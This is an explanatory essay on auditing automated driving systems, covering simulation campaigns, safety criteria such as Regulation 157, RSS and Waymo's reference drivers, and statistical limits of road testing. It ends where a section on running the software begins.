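# Simulating AI systems before deployment and evaluating them afterwards as a basis for auditability

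## What an audit needs before and after deployment

A system is auditable if an independent party can assess it, along with its records and documentation, against stated criteria. An inspector can often assess a simple machine by opening it up. This is much harder with an AI system that learned its behaviour from data, because the behaviour depends on millions of numerical parameters that nobody wrote by hand or can check one by one. One option is to judge such a system by what it does. The developer simulates its behaviour before release and records its behaviour in operation, and an auditor compares both with criteria written beforehand. Automated driving has taken this approach furthest, since it already has simulators, data recorders and approval rules.

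### A taxi and a car that cuts in

An everyday traffic situation is enough to explain most of the ideas an auditor needs. A driverless taxi is travelling at 50 km/h along a dry city street when a car from the next lane, doing 40 km/h, cuts in 15 metres ahead. If neither vehicle changes speed, they will collide in a little over five seconds.

The taxi is driven by an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task without a human driver. In *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI*, Fernández Llorca, Hamon and colleagues (2024) divide the system's work into layers. Localisation places the taxi on a digital map. Perception detects the other car and predicts where it is heading, ideally before it crosses the line. Planning computes a new path and speed, control converts these into braking and steering, and a management layer handles faults and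 data logging. Machine learning plays a large part in localisation, perception and planning, and a smaller one in control. A collision could start in any of these layers, and a witness on the pavement could not tell which from watching the crash. The cameras might miss the other car, the system might wrongly predict that the car will stay in its lane, or the planner might call for too little braking.

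The taxi's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions its makers designed it to handle. A cut-in on a dry street is inside the ODD of any city taxi, but the same cut-in on packed snow may be outside it. In that case, the auditor asks why the taxi was driving at all rather than how well it braked. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Herrera-Poyatos, Del Ser and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to AI systems in general, for which the conditions include the users, the data sources and the tasks.

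A scenario is much narrower than an ODD. It describes a road, its conditions and its road users over a short time, and a tester runs the system in it. Changing the gap from 15 metres to 12, or making the road wet, creates a new scenario, so one everyday manoeuvre yields thousands. A criterion is a condition, fixed before the test, that separates acceptable from unacceptable behaviour. For the cut-in, the criterion might be that the taxi never comes within two metres of the car ahead.

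Suppose the company has a recording of this cut-in, in which the taxi began to brake after one second, and engineers want to know how a new version of the software would have handled it. In an open-loop simulation, they feed the recorded sensor data to the new version frame by frame and compare its outputs with the recording, or with what a good driver would have done. The outputs don't affect the recorded data, so if the new version calls for braking half a second later than the old one, the next frame still shows the street from a taxi that braked when the old version did. In a closed-loop simulation, the system's actions change what happens next and what it then senses. Braking half a second late shrinks the gap by about 1.4 metres, and the simulator redraws the scene from the closer position, where the software has to continue.

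Whoever runs the simulation separately chooses how the other driver behaves. In log replay, other road users repeat their recorded movements, so the car cuts in along the same path at the same moment whatever the taxi does. A real driver who saw the taxi speed up might not have cut in.

### Auditability and its neighbours

Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, define an audit as a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation, typically of compliance with standards set beforehand. *AI auditing* (2024) defines it more loosely, as any evaluation of an AI system that is independent of the development process and serves accountability. Mökander (2023), in *Auditing of AI*, a review of the field, requires a predefined baseline, which may be a law, a company policy or a technical standard. All three require independence, so a developer's own test, however thorough,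 provides evidence for an audit but is not itself an audit.

Auditability is a property of a system and its documentation. Verma and colleagues distinguish it from transparency and explainability, which people often confuse with it. Transparency is the availability of information about a system's design, data, decision processes and use. Explainability is whether humans can see and understand its decision processes. Both help an auditor, but a system can be auditable without being inherently transparent or explainable.

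Accountability is a separate matter, because it concerns who answers for an outcome. In *Keeping AI Legal*, Etzioni and Etzioni (2016) describe a California policeman who stopped a Google self-driving car for holding up traffic by going too slowly. The passenger, the owner, the programmer and the car's computer were all candidates for a citation. Anyone with a record of the car's speed and the traffic code could have audited that drive, but the audit would not have settled who should pay the fine.

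A system can be explainable without being auditable. Suppose that after each manoeuvre the taxi's screen shows a sentence such as "Braking for a car entering the lane". Passengers can understand it, but if a separate program writes it after the fact, it may have little to do with why the taxi braked. *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (2024) warns that an explanation may not reflect the causal chain behind an output. If the company also keeps no sensor data, no record of the software version and no written standard for cut-ins, an outsider has nothing to check the sentence against.

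Conversely, a taxi can be auditable without being explainable. It might use one large neural network, whose internal workings no engineer could put into words, to turn camera images directly into steering and braking. If the company archives every software version, logs timestamped inputs and outputs, publishes its two-metre criterion, and lets an outside laboratory rerun recorded cut-ins and write new ones, the laboratory can find out whether the taxi meets the criterion without knowing why.

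An audit of behaviour can show that a system has a problem without tracing the cause. Mökander recalls a field experiment in which the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements with fictitious résumés that differed in the applicant's name. Those with white-sounding names were 50% more likely to bring a callback, which showed discrimination even though the researchers had no access to any employer's reasoning. *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* calls a system traceable only if an external auditor can follow the full causal chain from input to output, and concludes that no system relying on a black box qualifies. If auditability required traceability in that sense, the laboratory would not have audited anything, and any taxi that depends on large neural networks would fail at once. However, an audit of behaviour does not identify the cause of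 a failure. The engineer who has to repair the taxi needs to know the cause, and so, to a degree, does anyone who has to judge whether the failure will recur.

### Before deployment and after it

Ex ante means before deployment, and ex post means after deployment or after a particular event, such as a collision. Mökander divides technical audits into ex-ante audits, which evaluate a system before it reaches the market, and ex-post audits, which monitor its performance over time as it receives new inputs. He credits the distinction to a 2016 article by the Etzionis.

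In *Keeping AI Legal*, Etzioni and Etzioni explain why auditing an AI system before deployment is not enough. The systems they describe keep learning in use, so nobody can certify a self-driving car once and assume that its guidance will stay the same. They also think unaided humans can't keep up with these changes, so they proposed a second class of programs, "AI Guardians", to oversee the first. A guardian in a self-driving car would check the speed limit and the distance to other vehicles without tiring.

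The premise about learning is too strong for a taxi fleet whose operator freezes the software and changes it only by issuing a new version. The conclusion still holds, because the fleet's surroundings change even when its software does not. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) lists the ways this happens: the data a system receives shift over time, people adapt to its outputs, and unplanned uses appear. For example, local drivers might learn that the taxi always yields and start to cut in more closely than any driver in the test set did. A benchmark of the model also leaves the data collection, infrastructure and human use around it untested. Developers can also engineer their results on a test they know in advance, as Volkswagen did with emissions.

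The same division was already emerging in law. In *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring*, Mökander, Axente and colleagues (2021) interpret the European Union's proposed AI Act as a plan for auditing under other names, with an assessment before a high-risk system goes on sale and a plan for monitoring it for as long as it is in use.

Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues place auditability before deployment and accountability after it, while Vadlamani and colleagues mostly speak of evaluation before and auditing after. *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems* (2022) describes auditability as letting a third party check a model or its decisions ex ante, ex post or both. This last sense fits a scheme that relies on evidence from before and after deployment, and both are useful because each has limits. In simulation, a tester can have another vehicle cut in three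 metres ahead of a self-driving car in heavy rain a thousand times without hurting anyone, but the street is only a model. Evidence gathered after release comes from real streets, but the tester no longer chooses the scenarios, and the most revealing ones may injure someone.

### Why road driving alone is not enough

It would be simpler to skip the simulator and drive. The trouble is how little a clean record proves when failures are rare.

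Let *p* be the probability of failure in one trial, and suppose that *n* independent trials pass without a failure. The chance of such a run is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance drops to 5%, since any higher rate would make the clean run rarer than one in twenty. So the equation to solve is (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, and therefore

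*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If the taxi gets through 300 cut-ins without a collision, its true collision rate could still be as high as one in a hundred.

Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this kind of reasoning to road deaths in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report. Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, and there were 32,719 deaths in 2013, according to the report, or 1.09 per 100 million miles. Setting 3/*n* equal to that rate gives an *n* of about 275 million miles. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, a news account of the study, gives the same figure and reports that the researchers derived it from the binomial distribution, which also underlies the formula above. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to drive that far, according to a passage of the report that Smith (2018) sent to a system safety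 mailing list in *Autonomously Driven Car Kills Pedestrian*.

Driving 275 million miles without a death would support the claim that the fleet's death rate is no higher than the human rate, but wouldn't show whether it is lower. A single death along the way would raise the 3 in the formula to about 4.7 and the required distance to about 435 million miles. Injuries are far easier to study because they are more common. At the human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, a little under 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to support the same claim about injuries.

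When the study came out, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles, according to a statement by Paddock quoted in Fortune (2016). Even if no one had died in those miles, the upper bound on the death rate would have been about 230 per 100 million miles, some 200 times the human rate. Fleets have driven far more since then, but they accumulate that many miles mostly by carrying passengers, so the evidence comes too late to inform the decision to deploy.

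The formula also assumes that the trials are independent and share one failure probability, and road miles satisfy both assumptions poorly. Ten thousand miles on one quiet avenue largely repeat the same trial. Miles driven in sunshine are weak evidence of how the system drives in rain. A new software version partway through arguably restarts the mile count, unless someone can show that the change did not affect safety.

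Kalra and Paddock concluded that the industry would need new testing methods and that regulation would have to be adaptable. Simulation is an obvious candidate because a computer can run three million cut-ins before a test fleet encounters its first few hundred. The 3/*n* rule still applies in simulation. Three million runs without a failure put the failure rate below one in a million, with 95% confidence, but only for a simulated taxi among simulated drivers and for the chosen mix of cut-ins. Applying that bound to real streets requires further assumptions.

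### The argument in six conditions

Those premises and the ones an auditor needs to check the result afterwards form a single argument. If they all hold, an independent party can establish whether a system too complex to read met a stated standard before release and whether it still meets that standard in use. Strength in one premise does not make up for weakness in another. For example, an excellent data recorder will not correct a simulator that models wet brakes incorrectly, though it may help someone discover the error.

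1. Somebody fixed the criteria in advance. Before the first test there was a written statement of what the taxi must do when a car cuts in, precise enough that two auditors with the same data would reach the same verdict. Vadlamani and colleagues recall what can happen otherwise. The news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a tool in the US criminal justice system for estimating whether a defendant will reoffend, and argued that its false-positive rates showed racial disparities to the disadvantage of Black defendants. The developer answered that the tool was fair by another measure, calibration, under which a given score means the same risk in every group. The two sides were working from the same underlying data.

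2. The simulation covered the conditions that matter. These are the conditions inside the ODD that the taxi will often meet, plus the rarer ones in which a failure would do serious harm. In their article on auditing automated decisions, Mökander, Morley and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems*, ask that auditors be able to test typical and atypical scenarios alike. The number of runs is a poor guide to coverage, since a million gentle cut-ins on dry roads leave out the motorcycle that cuts in at night.

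3. The simulator was accurate enough for the use in question. Fernández Llorca and colleagues make a similar demand of physical test tracks, where a dummy car has to register on the sensors and also resemble real cars closely enough to draw the same response from the system. For a simulator, the reality gap, meaning the difference between what happens in the simulation and in the corresponding real situation, has to be small in relation to the criterion. If the simulated stopping distance may be off by three metres, a two-metre criterion cannot separate a pass from a failure.

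4. Operation left usable records. Together they form an audit trail, from which a reviewer can establish what the taxi sensed, decided and did, and which software version was running. Etzioni and Etzioni imagine a court trying to find out why a bank's lending program discriminated, and an expert witness who cannot help because the program kept no record of its steps. Missing records of that kind are partly a design choice. *Trustworthy AI* (2021) points to proposals for event data recorders in automated vehicles, on the model of the flight recorders in aircraft.

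5. A comparison of the prediction with the record can reveal a failed prediction. A simulation result implies a forecast, say that fewer than one cut-in in 100,000 will bring the taxi within two metres of the other car. Some possible set of road records has to contradict that forecast, and the fleet has to be large enough to produce such records in a reasonable time if the forecast is wrong. "The taxi handles cut-ins safely" fails this condition because it forecasts nothing definite. A forecast of one collision in ten billion cut-ins is definite enough, but a small fleet could run for decades without testing it.

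6. An independent party can check. Someone outside the chain of command that built the taxi can obtain the criteria, the scenarios, the simulator and the records, and can rerun enough of the work to catch a mistake. That person may sit in an outside laboratory or in an authority that applies the UN rules on automated driving. Mökander also admits a company's own audit department, provided that it operates independently of the people it audits. Verma and colleagues report that outsiders put little trust in internal audits, partly because companies rarely share the results. An outside auditor with no access to the simulator or the logs has the opposite problem, and can do little more than watch the taxi drive by.

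## Criteria that state in advance what counts as acceptable behaviour

Before anyone can test whether a taxi is "safe", someone must decide what to measure and which values count as a failure. Developers and regulators of automated driving do this in four ways. They can set a traffic rule or a fixed limit, such as a minimum following distance. They can use a surrogate measure, which shows how close a drive came to a crash. They can compare the system with a reference driver, a mathematical model of how a human would handle the same scenario. Or they can count harm, for example in injuries per million miles. These criteria often give different results, even for the ordinary cut-in from the previous section, in which a car doing 40 km/h moves in 15 metres ahead of a taxi doing 50 km/h.

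### Fixed limits, near misses and injuries

UN Regulation 157, published by the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), sets some of the most precise limits. It covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car on motorways. It does not cover a city taxi, but its limits can still be applied to the cut-in as an illustration. At 50 km/h the regulation requires a gap of 1.5 seconds, or 20.8 metres, so the other driver has left the taxi with less than the required distance. The regulation allows for this, but the system must restore the distance at the next opportunity without braking harshly.

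A separate limit determines when the system must avoid hitting a car that cuts in. It uses the time to collision (TTC), which for one vehicle behind another is the gap divided by the closing speed. If *v* is the closing speed in metres per second, the system must avoid the collision whenever

TTC > *v*/(2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds.

The formula describes a vehicle that does nothing for 0.35 seconds and then brakes at 6 m/s². Braking at that rate uses up *v*²/(2 × 6) metres of the gap before the speeds match, and dividing by the closing speed *v* turns that distance into a time. For the taxi, *v* is 2.8 m/s and the limit is 0.58 seconds, or a gap of 1.6 metres. If the other car were travelling at only 20 km/h, the limit would be 8.7 metres. The limit applies to the gap at the moment the other car's wheel is 30 cm past the lane marking, and the car's sideways movement must have been visible for at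 least 0.72 seconds before then.

Two auditors who check the same log against a limit set in advance will reach the same result. But the limit covers only the situations its drafters wrote down. According to Fernández Llorca and colleagues, older vehicle regulations set pass criteria for a handful of test conditions, while newer ones set requirements across a range of conditions and let authorities retest production vehicles against them.

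Surrogate measures apply to any drive, including the great majority that end without a crash. In the cut-in, the TTC is 15 metres divided by 2.8 m/s, or 5.4 seconds, which leaves plenty of time. But a taxi that follows two metres behind a car at exactly the same speed never closes the gap, so its TTC is infinite and it looks perfectly safe. TTC also does not account for how bad the crash would be. One alternative in *A Diversity Analysis of Safety Metrics Comparing Vehicle Performance* (2023) combines the time left before a collision with the kinetic energy of the collision.

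The choice of measure can greatly change how a system is judged. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) put several driver models through the same 3,620 simulated cut-ins. A model labelled Reg157 collided in 349 of them (10%), and a model that follows Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), described below, collided in 266 (7%). Under a time-to-collision (TTC) criterion, however, the Reg157 model failed 2,249 times (62%) and the RSS model 157 times (4%). The RSS model had more collisions than TTC failures, possibly because the cutting-in car sometimes hit it from the side, which a measure of the gap ahead can miss.

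Something similar happened to Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system, in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026). It passed a cut-in test of 108 runs without a collision. On a score based on TTC, 98 of those runs were "ultra-conservative", but on a score based on the smallest gap, only 20 were. By the 3/*n* rule from the previous section, the true collision rate could still be nearly 3%, even if the runs were independent.

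Outcome rates count the harms people want to prevent, so they avoid the question of which near misses matter. They still depend on how the outcome is defined. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, reports that 43% of its recorded collisions changed a vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph, which usually means dents and scratches. A fleet could have a poor collision rate and a good injury rate, or the reverse. The larger difficulty is that a new system has no outcome rate on the road before its release.

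### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

A fixed following distance says little about why that distance is enough. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, tried to derive one from a legal idea, the duty to take reasonable care. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), starts from five rules:

- Do not hit someone from behind.
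- Do not cut in recklessly.
- Right of way is given, not taken.
- Be careful where visibility is limited.
- If you can avoid an accident without causing another, you must.

RSS is meant to ensure that a car never causes a crash and can make up for reasonable mistakes by others. It does not guarantee that the car will never be in a crash, because a car boxed in on a motorway can do nothing if a neighbouring car swerves into it.

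For the rule about hitting someone from behind, the model imagines the worst case that a driver should reasonably expect. The car in front brakes as hard as it can. The car behind takes some time to respond, and may even be accelerating during that time, before it brakes at a rate it can be relied on to reach. The minimum safe distance is the gap that just prevents contact:

*d* = *v*₁*ρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v*₁ + *aρ*)²/(2*b*) − *v*₂²/(2*B*)

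If the result is negative, *d* is zero. Here *v*₁ is the speed of the rear car, *v*₂ the speed of the front car, *ρ* the response time and *a* the highest acceleration during that time. The rear car brakes at a rate of at least *b*, and the front car at a rate of at most *B*.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² during a response time of 0.5 seconds, then brakes at 4 m/s². The front car brakes at 8 m/s². During the response time, the rear car covers 10 metres at its original speed and another 0.25 metres through acceleration. It then needs 21²/8, or 55.1 metres, to stop from 21 m/s. The front car stops in 20²/16, or 25 metres. The minimum distance is therefore 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40.4 metres.

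Most of that figure comes from the two braking assumptions, as the same calculation with other values shows:

| Own braking (m/s²) | Lead braking (m/s²) | Minimum distance (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 58.8 |
| 4 | 8 | 40.4 |
| 6 | 8 | 22.0 |
| 4 | 6 | 32.0 |
| 4 | unlimited | 65.4 |

A developer who assumes 6 m/s² of own braking instead of 4 m/s² can follow at just over half the distance and still comply. The last row covers the case where the car in front can stop instantly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that traffic could not flow normally under this assumption. They argue that regulators should set the values, because these are in effect assumptions that drivers may make about one another. They also allow different values for wet or icy roads.

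A proof by induction shows that, given the values, a car which always responds as the model requires will never hit the car in front. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a formal verification of the model, has separate safety theorems for cars driving in the same direction and for cars driving towards each other. But the proof no longer applies if the car in front brakes at 9 m/s² when the model assumed at most 8, so an auditor who accepts the proof still has to check the brakes, the tyres and the response time.

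With the parameters from the worked example, the minimum distance for the cut-in is about 27 metres. The 15-metre gap is therefore dangerous under the model, and the taxi must start braking at 4 m/s² or more within half a second, even though its TTC of 5.4 seconds looks safe.

### The competent and careful driver

Regulation 157 requires a system not to cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. An annex defines "preventable" by describing a simulated "competent and careful" human driver. If this driver would have avoided the collision, the system should too.

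The model assumes that cars normally wander up to 0.375 metres from the centre of their lane, and the driver notices a cut-in only when the other car goes beyond that. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to evaluate the risk, and the brakes come on 0.75 seconds later. The driver never steers, and brakes only if the time to collision (TTC) is below 2 seconds. Braking then builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s².

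In the original cut-in, this driver does nothing at first, because the time to collision is 5.4 seconds. The driver starts braking when the gap has shrunk to 5.6 metres, and the two vehicles reach the same speed with about 4.3 metres between them. The collision is clearly preventable, so the taxi cannot be excused for causing it.

If the other car is doing 20 km/h instead of 40, the closing speed is 8.3 m/s. The taxi closes 9.6 metres during the 1.15 seconds of evaluation and delay, and another 7.0 metres while braking, so the model driver needs 16.5 metres to avoid a collision. If the other car is only 15 metres ahead when it leaves its normal wandering zone, the model driver hits it at a closing speed of about 17 km/h, and the collision counts as unpreventable. If the other car were doing 30 km/h, the dividing line between preventable and unpreventable collisions would be about 10 metres.

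"Unpreventable" here means that the modelled human driver could not have prevented the collision. *ReactBench-AD* (2026), a test of how AI driving models react to sudden hazards, uses a purely physical definition, under which a collision is unavoidable only if no constant braking of up to 8 m/s², applied from the start, could have prevented it. By that standard, the taxi would need only 4.3 metres behind the 20 km/h car. At any gap between 4.3 and 16.5 metres, a careful human as modelled would crash but an instantly reacting machine would not. UNECE expects automated systems to prevent some of these collisions, and the regulation also requires a system to avoid any collision that it safely can. An auditor should therefore not excuse a system's collision just because the modelled human could not have prevented it.

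A bigger problem is that the model may not behave like a competent and careful person. Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, tested it on 38 real cut-ins from a large American study of everyday driving, all near-crashes in which the human driver had avoided a collision by braking. The researchers replaced the human's reaction in each recording with the model's. The model braked in 34 of the events, later than the human in 27 of them, with a median delay of half a second, and it crashed in three. This is probably because its reaction time is the same however fast the other car cuts in.

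The same annex offers an alternative, the Fuzzy Safety Model, which anticipates a conflict and brakes gently at first. It avoided every crash, but it braked earlier than the human drivers in 28 of the 38 events, in one case for a car two lanes away. Judging a system against a model that brakes too late excuses crashes that people would avoid, while using one that brakes too early may fault the system for crashes that no person could prevent. The sample is small, and two thirds of its drivers were under 35. They were hardly chosen for their competence, which if anything makes the late braking of the "competent and careful" model look worse.

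### Waymo's attentive driver

Waymo built its own reference driver, NIEON ("non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict"), to represent someone who is sober, awake and already looking at the danger. Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022) concede in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* that nobody drives like this all the time, since everyone looks away now and then.

NIEON's response time is not fixed. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) explains the difficulty that led to this: in real traffic there is often no clear moment at which to start the clock. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) describes a solution in which the clock starts when surprising evidence first appears, and the driver responds once enough of it has built up. In NIEON, this becomes a straight line fitted to human data:

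response time = intercept + slope × ramp-up time,

where the ramp-up time runs from the start of the surprising event to its end. A lead car that brakes abruptly gets a quick response, while a slowly developing conflict gets a later one, as Waymo's *Benchmarking AV safety* (2022) explains. Lowering the intercept makes the model faster and the test harder. Waymo uses a lower intercept for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than for conflicts with vehicles. NIEON can also swerve. The simulation tries braking alone, swerving left and swerving right, and keeps the best result, a choice that no human gets to make with hindsight.

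To pass, Waymo's system must do at least as well as NIEON on both collisions and serious-injury events. It must do so within each group of similar scenarios, and also for vehicles as a whole and for vulnerable road users as a whole. An event counts as a serious-injury event if the estimated probability of a serious injury exceeds a threshold, such as 5% for a crash between vehicles or 1.5% for a child on foot.

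*Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 16 simulated conflicts reconstructed from fatal crashes, NIEON removed 84% of the serious-injury risk and Waymo's system removed 93%. That suggests NIEON is a demanding benchmark, at least for these crashes. But Waymo's researchers developed both the benchmark and the system being tested, so an outside auditor would want the parameters and the chance to rerun the comparison. In June 2026, Waymo (2026) introduced a successor to NIEON called ReD, for Reference Driver. The research behind it, *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues), aims to replace models that covered only particular scenarios or only parts of a response, such as its timing. A system that passes against NIEON may not pass against ReD, so a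 test result has to state which version of the benchmark was used.

A collision in Santa Monica showed that even a perfect model of reactions is incomplete. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo taxi struck a nine-year-old who was crossing mid-block in a school zone, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report by the NTSB, the US accident investigator. The child had come out from behind a tall SUV. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) states that the taxi braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, and that a fully attentive human in the same situation would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

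The comparison starts from the situation as it was, so it can't show whether a careful person would have approached more slowly on a school morning. In Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), the safety researcher Philip Koopman notes that young drivers have quicker reflexes but older drivers have much better safety records. McGraw Hill's *Child Hit by Waymo Self-Driving Car* (2026) reports that the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), expects to examine how the system is meant to behave around schools. A criterion for caution would have to cover the approach as well as the reaction, for instance by setting a maximum speed for passing parked cars that could hide a child.

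### When a criterion gives the wrong answer

Suppose the taxi can avoid the slow car only by crossing a solid line into an empty lane. A program that just counts line crossings will record a failure. Regulation 157, however, lets a system cross a lane marking in an emergency manoeuvre if its sensors cover the front, side and rear well enough to judge the risk. Both the regulation and the last of the RSS rules require a system to avoid an accident if it can do so without causing another. Because these rules set in advance which requirement gives way, the auditor can check whether a collision was imminent and whether the sensors showed the other lane to be empty. Otherwise, the company could decide after each event whether to call the crossing a fault or a rescue. The regulation's model driver does not help judge the crossing, since it can only brake.

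A fleet may also be safer on average but worse for one group. For example, if human drivers injured 67 people in vehicles and 10 on foot over some distance, and an automated fleet injured 30 in vehicles and 15 on foot over the same distance, total injuries would fall by about 40%, from 77 to 45, but pedestrian injuries would rise by half. Whether this fleet passes depends on how the criterion is worded. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) defines unreasonable risk by the "overall level of risk" to occupants and other road users, compared with a manually driven vehicle. If that level is read as a total, the fleet would pass. A fleet with the same pattern in simulation would fail Waymo's test, because good results with vehicles cannot offset bad ones with pedestrians.

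Waymo's groups follow the type of conflict and the kind of road user, so a system could do worse for people in wheelchairs and still pass. More groups would help, but each needs enough data. If a group appears in one encounter in a hundred, it takes a hundred times as many encounters to put the same bound on its failure rate as on the overall rate. The developer also has to name the groups before seeing the results, because anyone who tries enough groupings will find one that makes some group look bad, or one that hides a group's poor results.

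A system can also meet a criterion in a way that defeats its purpose. The taxi could satisfy the two-metre criterion by braking as hard as possible whenever a neighbouring car drifts, but the driver behind would then run into it. Waymo's collision count excludes collisions in which its vehicle is hit only in the rear. Kusano and colleagues argue that this does not affect the comparison, because the reference driver would have the same outcome. Their injury measure does include such collisions. The argument is weaker for a system that brakes far more often than the reference driver does. A second criterion that limits hard braking when nobody enters the lane would detect this behaviour.

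Tuning a system to the test is harder to catch. Fernández Llorca and colleagues warn that a manufacturer could adjust a system to recognise the standard pedestrian dummy while it still misses people in different clothes. Publishing the criterion but keeping some of the scenarios secret would reduce what manufacturers gain from such tuning.

### Equivalence to a careful human

Much of the regulation now under way relies on a general phrase. The draft UN rules for automated driving, for example, call for safety equivalent to that of a "competent and careful human driver". Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation, objected in comments sent to NHTSA in February 2026 that this comparison is "by itself insufficient without objective evaluation criteria". It accepts the careful human as a general idea, but argues that the phrase does not specify how to measure equivalence, so a manufacturer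 cannot certify that it complies and the regulator cannot check if doubts arise later.

The cut-in results support the objection. UNECE offers both of its driver models as guidance on what a careful human could prevent, but in the real near-crashes one model crashed three times and the other never crashed. Two auditors could therefore follow the guidance and reach opposite verdicts on the same collision. Requiring one model by law would end that disagreement, but it would also make the model's errors part of the legal standard, such as ignoring the other car's sideways speed when it reacts.

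This is one reason to word criteria in terms of outcomes. A rule that requires the fleet to cause no more injuries than human drivers in comparable service lets developers choose how to meet it, and it covers caution as well as reflexes. Developers also gain little by tuning their systems to a known test. The Commission's definition of unreasonable risk already has this form. The UN drafts take a similar approach in practice. A March 2026 meeting record quoted with UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) describes them as relying more on safety management, a safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail criteria. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

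Yet "no more injuries than human drivers" is as hard to measure as "careful human" until someone specifies which injuries count, which human drivers and roads to use for comparison, how many miles are enough, and how confident the regulator must be. Consumer Reports calls for companies to report one of these missing details, the miles driven with the system engaged, because crash counts mean little without it. The average human driver is also a lower standard than a careful one, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Consumer Reports cites a survey in which 68% of US adults wanted stricter safety standards for automated vehicles than for ordinary ones.

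An outcome rule that specifies those details is the better statement of what the public is owed, but nobody can apply it directly on the day of release. Until the fleet has driven enough to measure the outcome, the developer needs a substitute criterion, such as a minimum distance, a minimum time to collision (TTC) or a reference driver with published parameters. The developer also has to predict the injury rate for a system that meets this criterion. If the rate on the road is higher, either the criterion was too lenient or the test did not represent real driving conditions.

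## Simulation before deployment and the conditions it leaves untested

Once a developer has chosen a criterion, it can run a simulation campaign before release to estimate how often the system will fail that criterion. The developer derives scenarios from the ODD, turns them into numbers, uses road data to work out how common each one is, runs the software, scores every run against the criterion and reports how much of the ODD the runs covered. Any of these stages can leave out conditions, and the final failure rate does not show which ones are missing.

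### From the ODD to a test case

Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018), in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, describe scenarios at three levels of detail. A functional scenario is a description in words, such as "a car cuts in ahead of the taxi on a wet city street". Experts can discuss a list of these and notice what is missing. The vocabulary depends on the ODD. A motorway system needs terms for road layout and weather, while a system that parks cars in a garage needs terms for the building and perhaps none for the weather. A logical scenario replaces the words with variables and gives each one a range. A concrete scenario picks a single value for each variable, so that a simulator can run it and repeat it exactly. For the cut-in, the numbers might look like this:

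| Variable | Logical scenario | One concrete scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi's speed | 30–60 km/h | 50 km/h |
| Other car's speed | 10–60 km/h | 40 km/h |
| Gap at cut-in | 3–40 m | 15 m |
| Other car's sideways speed | 0.3–1.5 m/s | 0.8 m/s |
| Hardest braking the road allows | 3–9 m/s² | 8 m/s² |

*Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020) defines a test case as a scenario with pass/fail criteria.

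Ten values for each of these five variables give 100,000 concrete scenarios. At ten seconds each, one computer running in real time would finish in under 12 days. Five more variables, such as rain, sun angle and vehicle type, would raise the number to 10 billion and the time to about 3,200 years. Testers therefore run only a selection. One method in the review by Menzel and colleagues groups values that should produce the same behaviour into classes and tests one value from each class. Another tests the edges of each range. They point out that such methods generate tests systematically but give no meaningful measure of coverage. Grouping values into classes is also less reliable for a neural network than for hand-written code, because nobody can be sure that a network that brakes correctly at 15 metres will do so at 14.

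Developers also need a source for the functional scenarios. Kusano and colleagues report that Waymo's collision avoidance tests for San Francisco and Phoenix contained over 13,000 scenarios, which the company identified mainly from its own driving data. The European Commission's 2022 regulation divides scenarios into nominal (ordinary traffic), critical (such as heavy rain or low sun that dazzles a camera) and failure (a component breaks). A developer who tests only other drivers' mistakes would leave out the failure scenarios and many of the critical ones.

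A list of scenarios doesn't show how often each one occurs, so the developer estimates this by fitting probability distributions to recorded traffic. These distributions have to capture how the variables depend on one another. For example, drivers leave small gaps mostly in slow traffic, so a program that draws speed and gap separately would produce many three-metre cut-ins at 60 km/h, which hardly anyone attempts. The estimated failure rate would then be wrong even if every run were realistic.

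### Running the software

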